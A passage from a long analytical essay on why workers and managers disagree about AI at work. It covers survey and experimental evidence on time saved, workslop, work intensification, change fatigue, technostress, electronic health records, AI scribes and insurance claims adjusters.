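These figures greatly overstate what AI adds. Alex Liebscher, a research scientist at BetterUp, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that recipients spent only about 20 minutes more on each instance than if the sender had not used AI. If only 20 of the 116 minutes are due to AI, the annual cost for the same company falls from $8.9 million to about $1.5 million. Even the 20 minutes is a guess, because the recipients never saw the version the sender would have written without AI.

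Whether a team gains or loses time depends heavily on that comparison. Suppose a salesman uses AI to write a project summary in 30 minutes instead of 90, and a colleague then needs 116 minutes to understand and fix it. If she would have needed only 20 minutes for a summary he wrote himself, she loses 96 minutes and the team loses 36. If she would have needed 96 minutes, in line with Liebscher's comparison, she loses 20 minutes and the team gains 40. But if he sends the AI summary to five people who each lose 20 minutes, the team loses 40 minutes overall.

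BetterUp's published figures don't include how much time senders saved, so they can't show whether teams lose time overall because of workslop. Workslop also doesn't do much to explain why managers report saving more time than their staff do. Fortune (2025) reported that just under half of it passes between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of recipients said they got it from direct reports and 16% from managers or other superiors.

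A survey about people's own AI tools can easily miss the time they lose to colleagues' use of AI. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers, 55% of the 299 who answered said they spent time, on average 1.6 hours a week, handling material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. Their estimates of time saved excluded those hours because the question covered only their own AI tools. Engineers use AI far more than most office workers, and some of their suspicions may be wrong, so 1.6 hours is probably too high for a typical office.

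The engineers also described how they lost time when they used AI themselves. Of 67 substantive answers, 49% mentioned wrong or low-quality output, 21% prompting and steering, and 18% checking. Another 24% mentioned problems with the surrounding software, such as outages and login credentials. The calculation above excludes these software problems.

### Why two surveys disagree about hours saved

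Section, a company that sells AI training and coaching, surveyed knowledge workers for *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026). According to SmarterX's *New Data Shows a Huge Gap Between Executives and Employees*, 40% of non-managers said AI saved them no time, while 40% of executives said it saved them more than eight hours a week. BCG's results seem much more positive. Among regular AI users, 42% of individual contributors, 52% of managers and 60% of leaders said they saved at least a workday per week.

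| | Section | BCG |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 5,000 knowledge workers in the US, UK and Canada | 11,749 white-collar workers in 14 countries and regions |
| Employers | At least 1,000 employees | At least $100 million in revenue |
| People in the time-saved figures | Everyone, including those who never use AI | Regular AI users only |
| Individual contributors | 40% save no time | 42% save at least a workday a week |
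| Executives or leaders | 40% save more than eight hours a week | 60% save at least a workday a week |

The two results for individual contributors could both be true of the same workforce, because they describe opposite ends of the range of time saved. About 31 of every 100 individual contributors in BCG's survey save a workday, counting everyone and not just regular users, so the other 69 could easily include 40 who save nothing.

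SmarterX says the 40% in Section's survey save no time "when using AI". This is probably misleading, because most of the people who save no time may not use AI for work. Across all ranks in the survey, 25% never used AI for work and 24% saved no time.

However, the difference in denominators can't explain all of the disagreement. In Section's survey, 67% of non-managers saved less than two hours a week, so 33% saved two hours or more. For 31% to save a full workday, as in BCG's survey, nearly everyone in that 33% would have to save at least eight hours. This is very unlikely, since across all ranks in Section's survey, 55% saved two hours or more but only about a quarter of those, 14% of the total, saved eight or more. If the same proportion held among non-managers, about 8% of them would save a full workday.

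The mix of countries probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. BCG's sample includes India and the Middle East, where regular use is much more common than in the US. The date also matters, because AI use rose quickly after Section's survey, which EMARKETER's *AI Doesn't Offer Substantial Time Savings for the Majority of Employees* (2026) dates to between 26 September and 3 November 2025. In the June 2026 edition of Section's *The AI Proficiency Report*, which covers only the US, 67% of knowledge workers used AI at least weekly, up from 55% in October. Daily use rose from 22.5% to 36.7%.

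The surveys also reported time savings differently. Section sorted people into six bands, from no time saved to more than 12 hours, while BCG dropped outliers and reported the share who saved at least eight hours. Neither survey separated gross savings from net savings. This could matter a lot, because 52% of all BCG respondents said AI had increased the time they spent reviewing and correcting its output.

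For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) of the Bank of Korea surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They asked how AI had changed the time each of a worker's main tasks took, which is a more careful method than asking for one total. People who had used AI in the previous week saved 3.8% of their working time on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half saved almost nothing, and a small group lost time. Only a small minority reported saving 20%, the equivalent of one day in a five-day week.

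Suh and Oh's results suggest that Section's survey is closer to the truth about ordinary workers, at least for 2025. The executives' answers are harder to believe. Yotzov and colleagues found that only 7% of executives used AI for more than five hours a week. If the executives in the two surveys are similar, many of those in Section's must be saving more than eight hours a week from five hours of use or less. Some may be, if AI does work that would otherwise have taken a whole day. Others may be counting work that they would have given to an assistant, or overestimating the time saved.

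### When researchers measure the time

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used records from Microsoft's software, rather than self-reports, to measure how long people spent on email, in meetings and in documents. The experiment ran from September 2023 to October 2024 and included 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, but random assignment and automatic records leave less room for wishful thinking than a questionnaire does.

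Before the experiment, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. A Copilot licence cut this by 1.3 hours. For workers who became regular users because of the licence, using Copilot in at least half the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours. The researchers calculated this by dividing the average effect of a licence by the share of workers it turned into regular users, which the two estimates imply was about 36%. This method attributes the whole saving to regular users, so it overstates their gain if occasional users also saved time.

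Regular users replied to about as many email conversations as before, and gained almost four hours a week uninterrupted by email, in blocks of at least half an hour. But they spent no less time in meetings and completed no more documents. Dillon and colleagues argue that people can change how they handle their own inbox, but need colleagues to agree before they can shorten a meeting. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, so teams had little opportunity to reorganise.

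The records don't measure the full net effect on time. They don't show whether the emails got worse or whether recipients needed longer to deal with them. They also wouldn't count any time workers spent asking Copilot's separate chat window about their inbox as email time. Still, the drop in email time is good evidence that an ordinary office tool can save measurable time on a common task, even with the much weaker models of 2023 and 2024.

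Other measurements show that the effect of AI depends on the task. Lijo recounts an experiment in which consultants with AI worked 25% faster than those without it on tasks that suited it. On a task that the experimenters chose because AI handled it badly, they were also faster, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. A manager who saw only the completion times would have missed the drop in accuracy.

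Experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI in a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Lijo reanalysed the data on the 246 tasks and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how one averages across tasks. The programmers did each task only once, with or without AI, so the data can't show directly how often AI helped. Lijo calculates that it could have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. The experiment used tools from early 2025 and programmers who knew their software unusually well, so it is a poor guide to how much time a clerk gains or loses with AI today.

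Better models will reduce the time people spend correcting mistakes, but they will still have to check the work unless they are willing to trust it. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times faster than experts. When OpenAI's researchers added the time for an expert to review every answer and redo the bad ones, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast, which saved 11% to 28% of the time. Newer models make fewer errors, but Lijo calculates that reviewing every answer would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if GPT-5 never made a mistake.

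Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested whether people who use AI end up working fewer hours. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including office clerks, teachers and accountants, and linked their answers to official records of hours and pay. They compared users with similar non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT. They found no effect on recorded hours or earnings, and could rule out average changes of more than 2%.

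The study found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains. In an earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at 3%, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. Workers could have saved that hour without changing their recorded hours, since someone who finishes a report early and starts another still works a full day. But the records are equally consistent with workers overestimating what they save, a possibility Humlum and Vestergaard raise, citing METR's experiment.

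### Where the saved time goes

Humlum and Vestergaard found that 85% of Danish users said they spent the time AI saved them on other job tasks, and about 30% said they spent more time on the task that AI had sped up. Fewer than 10% said they used it for more breaks or leisure.

AI creates some of the extra work. In workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 18% where employers promoted them. Of the new tasks that involved AI, 35% were reviewing its output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 4% reported new work. Among teachers who didn't use chatbots, 10% did, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use of AI.

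Suh and Oh came to nearly the opposite conclusion in Korea, where they think workers mainly take the saved time as free time during the working day. They asked people how much they produced compared with before they used AI, and found almost no correlation (0.008) between time saved and change in output. They infer that much of the time must go on leisure, since people who save more time don't produce more.

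The Korean evidence for leisure is indirect. People's estimates of their own output are rough, and random errors in either answer push a correlation toward zero. The Danish researchers asked workers directly what they did with the time they saved, but workers may hesitate to admit in a survey that they spend it resting. The share that becomes leisure could well lie between the two accounts, and workplaces in the two countries may differ.

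In BCG's survey, 66% of individual contributors who used AI regularly said their organisation gave them little or no guidance on what to do with the time it saved, compared with 52% of leaders. Among the individual contributors, 58% didn't put the time into more strategic work, compared with 36% of leaders. A payroll clerk may have no strategic work to do, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But a director who spends a saved hour on a plan she cares about has more reason to value that hour than a clerk who gets another batch of forms. In Workday's survey, 32% of organisations used the saved time to increase workloads.

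### How a real saving can feel like a loss

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, saw extra work build up at a US technology company with about 200 employees. They describe their research in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, a Harvard Business Review article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership. Over eight months in 2025, they observed the office two days a week, followed internal communication channels and interviewed more than 40 people. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

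Employees worked faster, took on more kinds of work and worked during more hours of the day. Product managers and designers began writing code, and engineers then had to review and finish it. People sent prompts during lunch and in meetings, or typed one last request before leaving their desks. They also kept several jobs going at once because AI could work on some in the background. As the faster pace became normal, people felt more pressure to keep up, often without a boss explicitly demanding it. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but concluded that "you just work the same amount or even more."

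Ye told Laura Counts that employees were often positive about individual moments with AI, when they felt momentum and were able to do new things. But some felt busier and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole. The same person could therefore give a pollster different answers depending on whether the question was about a single task or a whole week.

An invented example shows how both answers can be accurate. A claims handler processes 20 claims a week at two hours each, which takes 40 hours. AI cuts the time per claim to an hour and 40 minutes, so she could process 24 claims in the same 40 hours. Her manager notices the speed and starts to expect 26, which take 43 hours and 20 minutes. The manager correctly reports that each claim takes 17% less time, but the handler is also right that her week is more than three hours longer.

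Expectations for quality can also rise. In BCG's survey, 60% of respondents said AI had raised the standard for acceptable work. 67% said it had taken over simpler tasks and left them with complex, high-stakes ones, so the same hours may be more tiring.

Ye and Ranganathan's study is good evidence of how work can expand, but not of how often it does. They studied one small technology company, had no comparison group without AI and did not measure total working hours. In Dillon and colleagues' experiment, a Copilot licence *reduced* the time workers spent on email outside their normal hours by about 18 minutes a week, and by an estimated 50 minutes for regular users.

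The difference may arise because participants in the Copilot experiment typically had only one close colleague with the same tool. Their managers had little reason to expect more from a whole team, so workers could keep the time they saved. At the technology company everyone had access, and unusually fast work could become the standard. If this explanation is right, the first people to get a tool will tend to enjoy it more than those who get it in a company-wide rollout, even if it saves both groups the same time per task. The two studies aren't enough to establish this, because they also differ in their tools, workers and measures.

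### Tools that don't know the job

How much time AI saves also depends on how much information the tool has about the job. For *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals who often used AI, including a radiologist, an accountant and an event organiser. Developers use "context" to mean the text and data a model receives with a request, but for professionals it also includes their clients, their working relationships and the purpose of the project. When a tool lacked this wider context, it tended to produce generic answers that made extra work for the user.

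Suppose an accountant asks an AI tool to write to a client about a late payment. The tool has no record that the client disputed last year's bill or that a partner at the firm promised an extension by phone. The accountant can add these facts to the prompt or correct the letter afterwards. Either way, she must read the letter more carefully than one she wrote herself. If explaining the situation takes as long as writing the letter, she saves no time, even if the tool writes well.

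Companies can give AI tools access to files and past messages, which should help when the necessary facts are written down. It helps much less when the facts were only spoken, such as a promise made by phone. Copilot may have saved time on email partly because an email chain often contains most of what a person needs to summarise it or reply.

Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, found a similar pattern when the German research organisation Fraunhofer tried Copilot. Staff considered it most useful for clearly structured tasks involving text. On a scale from −3 to +3, scientists' average rating of its usefulness rose from 0.42 in late 2024 to 1.09 the following spring, while administrative staff's rose from 0.94 to 1.35. Scientists may have needed time to learn which parts of their work it suited. But the two surveys had only 106 and 90 respondents,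 who were mostly different people, and Microsoft updated the tool repeatedly between them. The ratings also measure perceived usefulness rather than time saved or lost.

In Korea, Suh and Oh found that AI saved time on average in 140 of the 156 tasks they analysed. The largest savings, at 11.8%, were in problem-solving and data analysis. Ten tasks took longer with AI, mainly those involving physical coordination or customer complaints. Someone handling a complaint often needs to know what happened and how the customer feels, and a chatbot may not have that information.

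Less experienced workers saved more time, with a gap of about 1.9 percentage points for every 20 years of experience. Newcomers may have more to learn from a chatbot, while experienced staff may rely on knowledge of the job that it lacks. Executives tend to be experienced, so the large savings they report are more puzzling. They may have more tasks that suit AI, or they may do less of the checking and repair themselves.

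Workers sometimes decide that an AI tool isn't worth using because its output needs too much correction. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), an interview study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes workers who used AI to draft material for clients. They valued a draft only once they had made it safe to send. When a draft didn't fit local conditions, they adapted it or replaced parts, and some stopped using AI for that work when the changes took too much effort. A manager looking at a usage dashboard could easily mistake their decision to stop for reluctance to learn.

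## Fatigue with repeated digital change

Change fatigue is exhaustion from too many organisational changes, whatever the merit of each. Even a tool that saves time takes effort to learn, and staff who have recently had to learn several others may have little energy left for another. This could explain why workers complain about an AI tool that would help them, but they might also complain because they dislike AI or have too much to do.

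### What the scales measure

In 2011 Bernerth, Walker and Harris published a six-item scale of change fatigue, based on data from change consultants and a US manufacturer that had been through many changes in three years. *Identifying Change Fatigue in Nurses From Southwestern China via Latent Profile Analysis* describes how respondents rate statements such as "I am tired of all the changes in this organization" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The other five statements are that the organisation starts too many initiatives, the amount of change is overwhelming, staff have to change too many things, they are constantly asked to change something, and they would like some stability before any more change.

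None of these statements mentions technology or the quality of the changes. A clerk could score high because of two mergers and an office move, while a colleague who hates AI but has seen few changes should score low. The statement about stability is less useful for telling these two workers apart, because anyone who likes things as they are would agree with it.

Bernerth, Walker and Harris found that employees with more change fatigue were more exhausted, and that exhausted employees were less committed and more inclined to leave. The finding doesn't show whether the fatigue or the exhaustion came first, since an exhausted person may find any change excessive. The Center for Creative Leadership's *Cumulative Cost of Change* (2015) notes that reactions to workplace change range from active resistance to enthusiasm, and asks whether some people gain energy from it. Because reactions vary,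 asking staff how fatigued they are is a better way to gauge fatigue than counting their employer's rollouts.

*Analysis of the potential profile and influencing factors of nurses' change fatigue* used the scale with 650 nurses whose work included an internet-based nursing service. It put 19% in a high-fatigue group, 41% in a moderate group and 40% in a low one. The groups were formed by a statistical method that sorts people with similar answers together, not by a medical threshold. The scale's statements cover every change in the organisation, so the results can't show how much of the fatigue was due to the online service.

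Technostress is strain caused by having to use and keep up with information technology. Ragu-Nathan, Tarafdar and colleagues (2008), in *The Consequences of Technostress for End Users in Organizations*, studied its effect on job satisfaction and commitment. The scale researchers now use has five parts. The definitions and sample statements below follow *The mediating role of coping behavior on the age-technostress relationship*, which asked workers how often each statement applied to them, from never to always.

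| Part of the scale | What it covers | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Techno-overload | Pressure to work faster and longer | "I am forced by this technology to work much faster" |
| Techno-invasion | Being permanently available | "I feel my personal life is being invaded by this technology" |
| Techno-complexity | Feeling incompetent with the technology | "I need a long time to understand and use new technologies" |
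| Techno-insecurity | Feeling replaceable | "I am threatened by coworkers with newer technology skills" |
| Techno-uncertainty | Feeling that the technology constantly changes | "There are constant changes in computer software in our organization" |

In a survey of 608 technology users, Ragu-Nathan and colleagues found that people with more technostress were less satisfied with their jobs and, in turn, less committed to their employers. Technical support, help with learning and involvement in new systems were associated with higher satisfaction. The researchers also analysed the five parts of technostress separately, controlling for this support. Work overload, invasion of personal time and job insecurity were each associated with lower satisfaction, but constant software change was not. This makes it harder to blame fatigue on the number of new systems, since respondents seem to have minded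 these other effects of technology more than how often it changed. But this was one survey, done long before chatbots, and the pace of change may be more tiring now.

EDUCAUSE Review's *Identifying Change Fatigue in Teams* (2025) describes overload as a temporary excess of tasks, while change fatigue can outlast its cause. It also separates fatigue from resistance, which is unwillingness rather than depletion. For example, an accountant who is exhausted at year-end but has used the same software for a decade is overworked, and should recover in the spring. A well-rested colleague who objects to AI on ethical grounds is resistant rather than fatigued.

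Mental strain from AI use is a narrower concept than change fatigue or technostress. It is the effort or tiredness of using the tool itself, such as the effort of judging whether a fluent draft is right. Someone could feel it even if they liked the tool and had seen no other changes for years.

### Electronic health records

Electronic health records (EHRs), the software in which clinicians write notes, order tests and answer patients' messages, are probably the best-studied case of a digital system imposed on skilled staff. In the US, the HITECH Act of 2009 offered payments to hospitals and doctors who demonstrated "meaningful use" of approved software, for example by prescribing electronically. The aims were better care and lower costs, according to HIT Consultant (2013). AJMC's *EHR Adoption in US Hospitals Progresses, but Challenges Persist* reported that, from 2015, hospitals in the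 Medicare part of the scheme faced financial penalties if they fell short.

Under this pressure, the share of hospitals with an EHR rose from 9% in 2008 to 99% in 2020, and the share of office-based physicians with one rose from 17% to 91% in 2024, according to *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026). Doctors employed by those hospitals had little say in the decision.

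*Characterization of Electronic Health Record Use Outside Scheduled Clinic Hours* describes a 2005 review that warned that EHRs would probably not reduce documentation time, particularly for physicians.

For *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky et al., 2016), observers followed 57 US physicians for 430 hours. The physicians spent 27% of the office day face to face with patients and 49% on the electronic health record (EHR) and desk work. The 21 who kept diaries reported another one to two hours of work each night, mostly in the EHR. The study didn't compare EHRs with paper charts, which also took time, so it can't show how much work the software added.

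*Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Beasley and colleagues, 2017) measured how long 142 family physicians in Wisconsin spent in the electronic health record (EHR) from the software's logs, which were checked against direct observation. Scaled to a full-time job, the physicians spent 5.9 hours per weekday in the EHR, including 1.4 outside clinic hours. Clerical tasks took 44% of their EHR time. The study's figure of an 11.4-hour workday is less reliable, because the researchers defined clinic hours as 8am to 6pm and added the 1.4 hours to that ten-hour day.

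How researchers define active use also affects the result. *Analyses of electronic health records utilization in a large community hospital* (Verma, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020) counted a minute only if it contained enough typing, clicking or mouse movement. It found that doctors at a Brooklyn hospital averaged 3.8 hours a day, below the four to six hours estimated in earlier surveys. Arndt and colleagues kept counting through pauses of up to 90 seconds. The two groups of doctors also did different work, so the definition probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

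Besides the problems with the software itself, doctors had new work to do. Arndt and colleagues note that doctors now had to enter orders they used to give aloud, such as one for an X-ray. The EHR also made it easy for other people to send doctors work. Between 2013 and 2016, patients' use of the online portal rose by 62% in the health system they studied, while the number of visits per patient stayed flat. Most doctors had no time set aside for the extra messages.

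Melnick, Harry and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability as a Predictor of Task Load*, asked 848 US physicians to rate their EHRs on a standard ten-item usability questionnaire. The average score was 46.1 out of 100, which is an F and lower than Microsoft Excel's score. Physicians who rated their EHR as easier to use reported a lighter workload and had lower odds of burnout. But usability explained only about 3% of the variation in workload, so exhaustion blamed on a bad interface may come mostly from long hours and the job itself.

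How much workers dislike a system depends on more than the product. In *EMR usability and patient safety*, a national survey of 1,933 physicians, differences between products accounted for 38% of the variation in usability ratings, while differences between hospitals using the same product accounted for 51%. Hospitals' choices about setup, training and hardware could contribute to the second figure. Two nurses at different hospitals who say they are sick of the system may therefore have had quite different experiences of the same software.

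The burden of electronic health records (EHRs) has been slow to ease. A Canadian mental health organisation spent five years working with its physicians to reduce it. In *Assessing the Impact on Electronic Health Record Burden After Five Years*, the share of respondents reporting burnout was about a quarter both before and after that work. In the recent time-and-motion study *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, computer work still came to about half of every scheduled shift hour, including work done after the shift.

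The most promising relief has come from ambient scribes, AI software that listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six US health systems and found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but it had no control group. Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial of 238 physicians, in which scribes reduced work exhaustion by 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 4 over 12 weeks. The trial is one of 21 studies of clinicians reviewed by Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*. The gain is modest, and according to the review, the evidence on scribes comes from volunteers who adopted them early. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every new system adds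 to workers' burden.

### Does AI cause a strain of its own?

Other clinical AI tools had worse results. When a children's emergency department introduced AI alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, staff's average workload score rose from 43 to 57. In a German hospital, radiologists using AI to help read prostate scans took 23.1 minutes per case instead of 15.7, with no reduction in workload. AI scribes may have done better because they take over a chore doctors already had, while alerts and marked-up scans give them something extra to judge. But Gong, Bang and Lee rate the certainty of the findings on alerts and scans as very low, and none of the 21 studies used a validated instrument to measure the burden of checking AI.

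In BCG's survey, the largest of office workers, 41% of 9,923 regular AI users said AI had increased their cognitive load, which BCG also calls mental strain, and 67% said they enjoyed work more. People with a higher load were more likely to enjoy their work, by 43 percentage points among those who had used AI regularly for less than six months and by 21 points among those who had done so for more than a year.

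The 41% therefore does not measure fatigue. A marketing assistant who now plans campaigns instead of formatting slides may think harder all day and be happier at the end of it. BCG describes the early enjoyment as a honeymoon that fades, but it compared newer users with more experienced ones rather than following the same people over time.

Researchers from BCG and the University of California, Riverside, looked for fatigue directly in a smaller survey. They coined "brain fry" for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's mental capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) puts the share affected at 14%. Rogelberg's *'AI brain fry' is real* (2026) reports that some of the 1,488 full-time US workers surveyed described a "fog" or "buzzing" that made them step away from the computer.

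Overseeing AI tools was the most tiring part of using them. Workers whose tools needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. The CHRO Association's *Patterns in AI Use* reports that using AI for routine tasks was associated with less burnout but not with less mental fatigue.

The survey results on heavy AI use don't directly measure fatigue with repeated change. People who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but those who used four or more reported a sharp drop. Among people with "brain fry", 34% intended to quit, compared with 25% of the rest. Using four tools at once is different from adopting four new systems in succession, and a person could use the same four for years. The survey also can't rule out that people in demanding jobs both supervise more AI and feel more tired for other reasons.

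Managers were among the least likely to report brain fry, and marketing and HR staff were the most likely. But in BCG's larger survey, leaders reported the most added load. The surveys covered different countries and job categories, which may fully explain the difference. It's also possible that AI gives leaders more to think about, but they spend less of the day reading its output line by line.

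Researchers can adapt the older scales to AI. *Mental health in the "era" of artificial intelligence* used the five parts of the technostress scale to ask about stress from AI. An existing scale is a better starting point than a new term because it allows comparison with other technology. However, a high score still wouldn't show whether earlier systems had already worn the respondent out.

Change fatigue and the strain of supervising AI should respond to different remedies. If an employer made no changes to its software for a year, workers tired of change should start to recover, but those tired of checking AI output would still have just as much to check.

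### Judging a new tool by the last one

The burden of a new system usually comes before the benefit. *When workplace technology feels like a threat, not a shortcut* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises a review by Veronika Cieslak and Carmen Valor of 63 studies of resistance to digital technology at work. The review describes four routes to resistance. One is extra work, for example when staff must learn a platform without any reduction in their targets, or enter the same information in two systems during the changeover. The others are loss of status, loss of control and isolation from colleagues, which can lead workers to resist even when they are not tired.

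A series of good tools can leave staff worse off. Suppose each new system takes 30 hours to learn and then saves an hour a week. If the employer replaces it after 26 weeks, the worker has lost four hours. After four such systems in two years, she has lost 16 hours, even though each was faster than the one before. When a fifth arrives, her manager focuses on the hour it will save each week, but she has another 30 hours of learning ahead of her.

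A worker who doubts that a new AI tool will help may be making a reasonable forecast, or she may be worn out by repeated change. If her doubt is a forecast, it should respond to evidence, so she should become less sceptical if she tries the tool and it saves her time in the first week. If she is worn out, she may never try it. Offering a trial therefore gives employers a rough way to tell the two apart, though a worker who has heard many promises may also refuse.

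US physicians had good reason to distrust new software after a decade of EHRs, but many still welcomed ambient scribes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs, 70% of the 141 who used a scribe said it reduced their mental load during consultations, and only 2% said it increased it. Evidently, people can like a tool that removes work they hate even after bad experiences with earlier technology. But these GPs were current users, and doctors who had lost patience with technology were probably less likely to be among them.

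A little evidence suggests that the way an employer handles a system affects how staff see it. *The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout* found that physicians who were content with communication about EHR updates were less likely to blame the EHR for burnout. This may be partly because unhappy people rate everything lower, including the emails about updates. Researchers have largely not tested whether a bad experience with one system carries over to an AI tool. The surveys of AI strain report results by rank, function and type of use, but not by how many earlier systems people had been through or how those had turned out.

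### A tired worker who uses a chatbot at home

A hospital receptionist might dread every new system at work but happily ask ChatGPT about recipes and her son's homework in the evening. She evidently doesn't dislike AI itself, though she could still object to what her employer wants it for. Change fatigue would explain her behaviour well, because the scale measures fatigue with changes in the organisation, and a chatbot on her own phone isn't one. At home she doesn't have to run an old system alongside it, meet a target or keep using it.

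Other explanations fit those differences just as well. She may resent being told which tool to use, worry that her employer is watching, or find the hospital's version worse than her own. She also has much more to check at work, where a wrong appointment could delay a patient's treatment, than at home, where a bad recipe would only spoil dinner.

Nordqvist points to German staff who try public AI tools before their employers have approved any, and notes that resistance and informal use can appear in the same workplace. They may not appear in the same person, though. If half an office experiments with chatbots and the other half avoids them, a survey of the office would find plenty of resistance and informal use, even if no one combined the two as the receptionist does.

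A hospital could learn more by offering the chatbot she already uses, with no target, to departments that had just been through several system changes and to similar departments that had not. If fatigue is the cause, fewer people should take it up in the departments with more changes, even though using it is voluntary. If take-up is equally high in both and drops only when managers make the tool compulsory, the hospital should look at the requirement to use it rather than the number of earlier system changes.

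## Who bears the costs and who gains

Even well-rested workers may dislike a new tool if they do the work of making it succeed and somebody else benefits. This explanation rests on three premises:

- Staff bear most of the costs of the tool, such as learning it, checking its output and taking the blame for its mistakes.
- Much of the gain goes to managers or to the owners of the business.
- People don't welcome a tool that costs them more than it returns.

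If all of these are true of a tool, managers will like it and staff won't, and both will be right about how it affects them. They can disagree without anyone being tired, badly informed or hostile to technology. But this explanation shouldn't hold where staff keep a good share of the gain, so it can't account for every complaint about AI.

### Grudin's shared calendar

In *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, the computer scientist Grudin (1988) made this argument about software that groups use together, which researchers call computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW). Companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such software and got little or nothing back. Grudin thought the technology was only part of the problem.

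His simplest example is a feature that schedules meetings automatically. A manager lists the people she wants to meet, and the software searches their electronic calendars for a time when they are all free. This works only if everyone keeps their calendar up to date. At the time, those who did were mostly managers and executives, whose secretaries did it for them. Their subordinates had no secretary and little use for an electronic calendar, so the software would find their weeks empty and book meetings that clashed with their real commitments. To prevent that, each subordinate would have to do extra clerical work so that the manager could arrange meetings faster.

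Such a feature can benefit the company and still leave most of its users worse off. Suppose ten employees each spend six minutes a week updating their calendars, an hour in total, and their time costs the company $30 an hour. If this saves their manager an hour a week, which costs the company $80, the company gains $50 a week, but all ten employees lose time.

Grudin blamed the decision to build such features on managers' intuition. People are good at guessing what will help someone like themselves, and a manager who chooses word processors well may trust the same instinct about group software. She sees how the scheduler would help her but overlooks the upkeep it requires of others. Nicholas Bloom suspects that employees don't see the full picture of AI, but by Grudin's account managers overlook things too.

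Staff may respond by pretending to use the software. Grudin describes a project-management system in which an employee reported a priority problem and began to receive automatic requests for progress reports, which would go to the chief executive. Employees soon stopped reporting priority problems. When the system alerted its administrator that they had stopped using it, they wrote small programs that opened files and changed the dates. The company eventually withdrew the system.

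These are case studies and second-hand accounts, so they show how unequal burdens can ruin a product but not how often they do. The imbalance can also fade. Grudin thought programmers might once have resented documenting their code, but that later recruits accepted it as part of the job. Shared calendars are now ordinary office software.

Unlike a meeting scheduler, a chatbot can benefit a clerk even if nobody else in the office uses it. The argument therefore applies to AI mainly when one person's use makes work for another. Workslop resembles the recorded voice messages that Grudin discussed, which were quicker for the speaker but harder for the listener to skim or correct. He expected people to tolerate this if they sent as many messages as they received, and colleagues at the same level exchange much of today's workslop. The extra work is harder to accept when it always falls on the same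 people, as it can when management automates one stage of a process and leaves the errors to whoever handles the next.

### Insurance claims adjusters

Claims adjusters investigate insurance claims and work out how much the insurer should pay. Claims Journal reports that 98% of their Glassdoor comments about AI between June 2025 and May 2026 were negative, compared with 81% in insurance as a whole and 53% across all jobs.

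*You Know Who Really Hates AI?* (Taylor, 2026) describes the AI tools used to handle insurance claims. A chatbot may take the customer's first report of a loss. Other software estimates the cost of damage from photos, so that nobody has to visit the house, or summarises hundreds of pages of medical records. Some systems read a customer's photos and receipts and pay the claim within seconds. At Lemonade, an insurer founded on a promise to replace bureaucracy with bots, a chatbot was taking 96% of first reports by the end of 2025, and automation handled about 55% of all claims.

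Ahmad Jackson was an adjuster at a large insurer that began using AI to set up claims. He told Taylor that he and his colleagues were then flooded with claims the AI had miscategorised, and had to send them on to the right department. The AI's summaries also contained false details. When he unknowingly repeated these to claimants or their lawyers, they took out their anger on him. Sandy Avina, a former adjuster who now advises insurers, said customers often don't realise AI made the mistake and assume the adjuster did.

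In a review quoted by Claims Journal, an employee complained of often spending 15 to 20 minutes correcting AI mistakes because supervisors didn't verify anything. A survey of hours saved could record those minutes, but not the blame workers take. An adjuster may spend only five minutes on the phone with a furious claimant and still think about the call all evening.

Jackson left for another insurer but still finds AI helpful for administrative tasks and what he considers nuisance calls, such as extending a customer's car rental by a few days. His resentment of a tool that created chores didn't extend to tools that remove them, as we would expect if workers judge AI by its costs and gains for them. Geoffrey Conrad, a claims executive in Alabama, used the word "fatigue" when he spoke to Taylor. But he also objected to AI replacing people and to insurers giving it "the keys", and a pause in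 new software would not address either objection.

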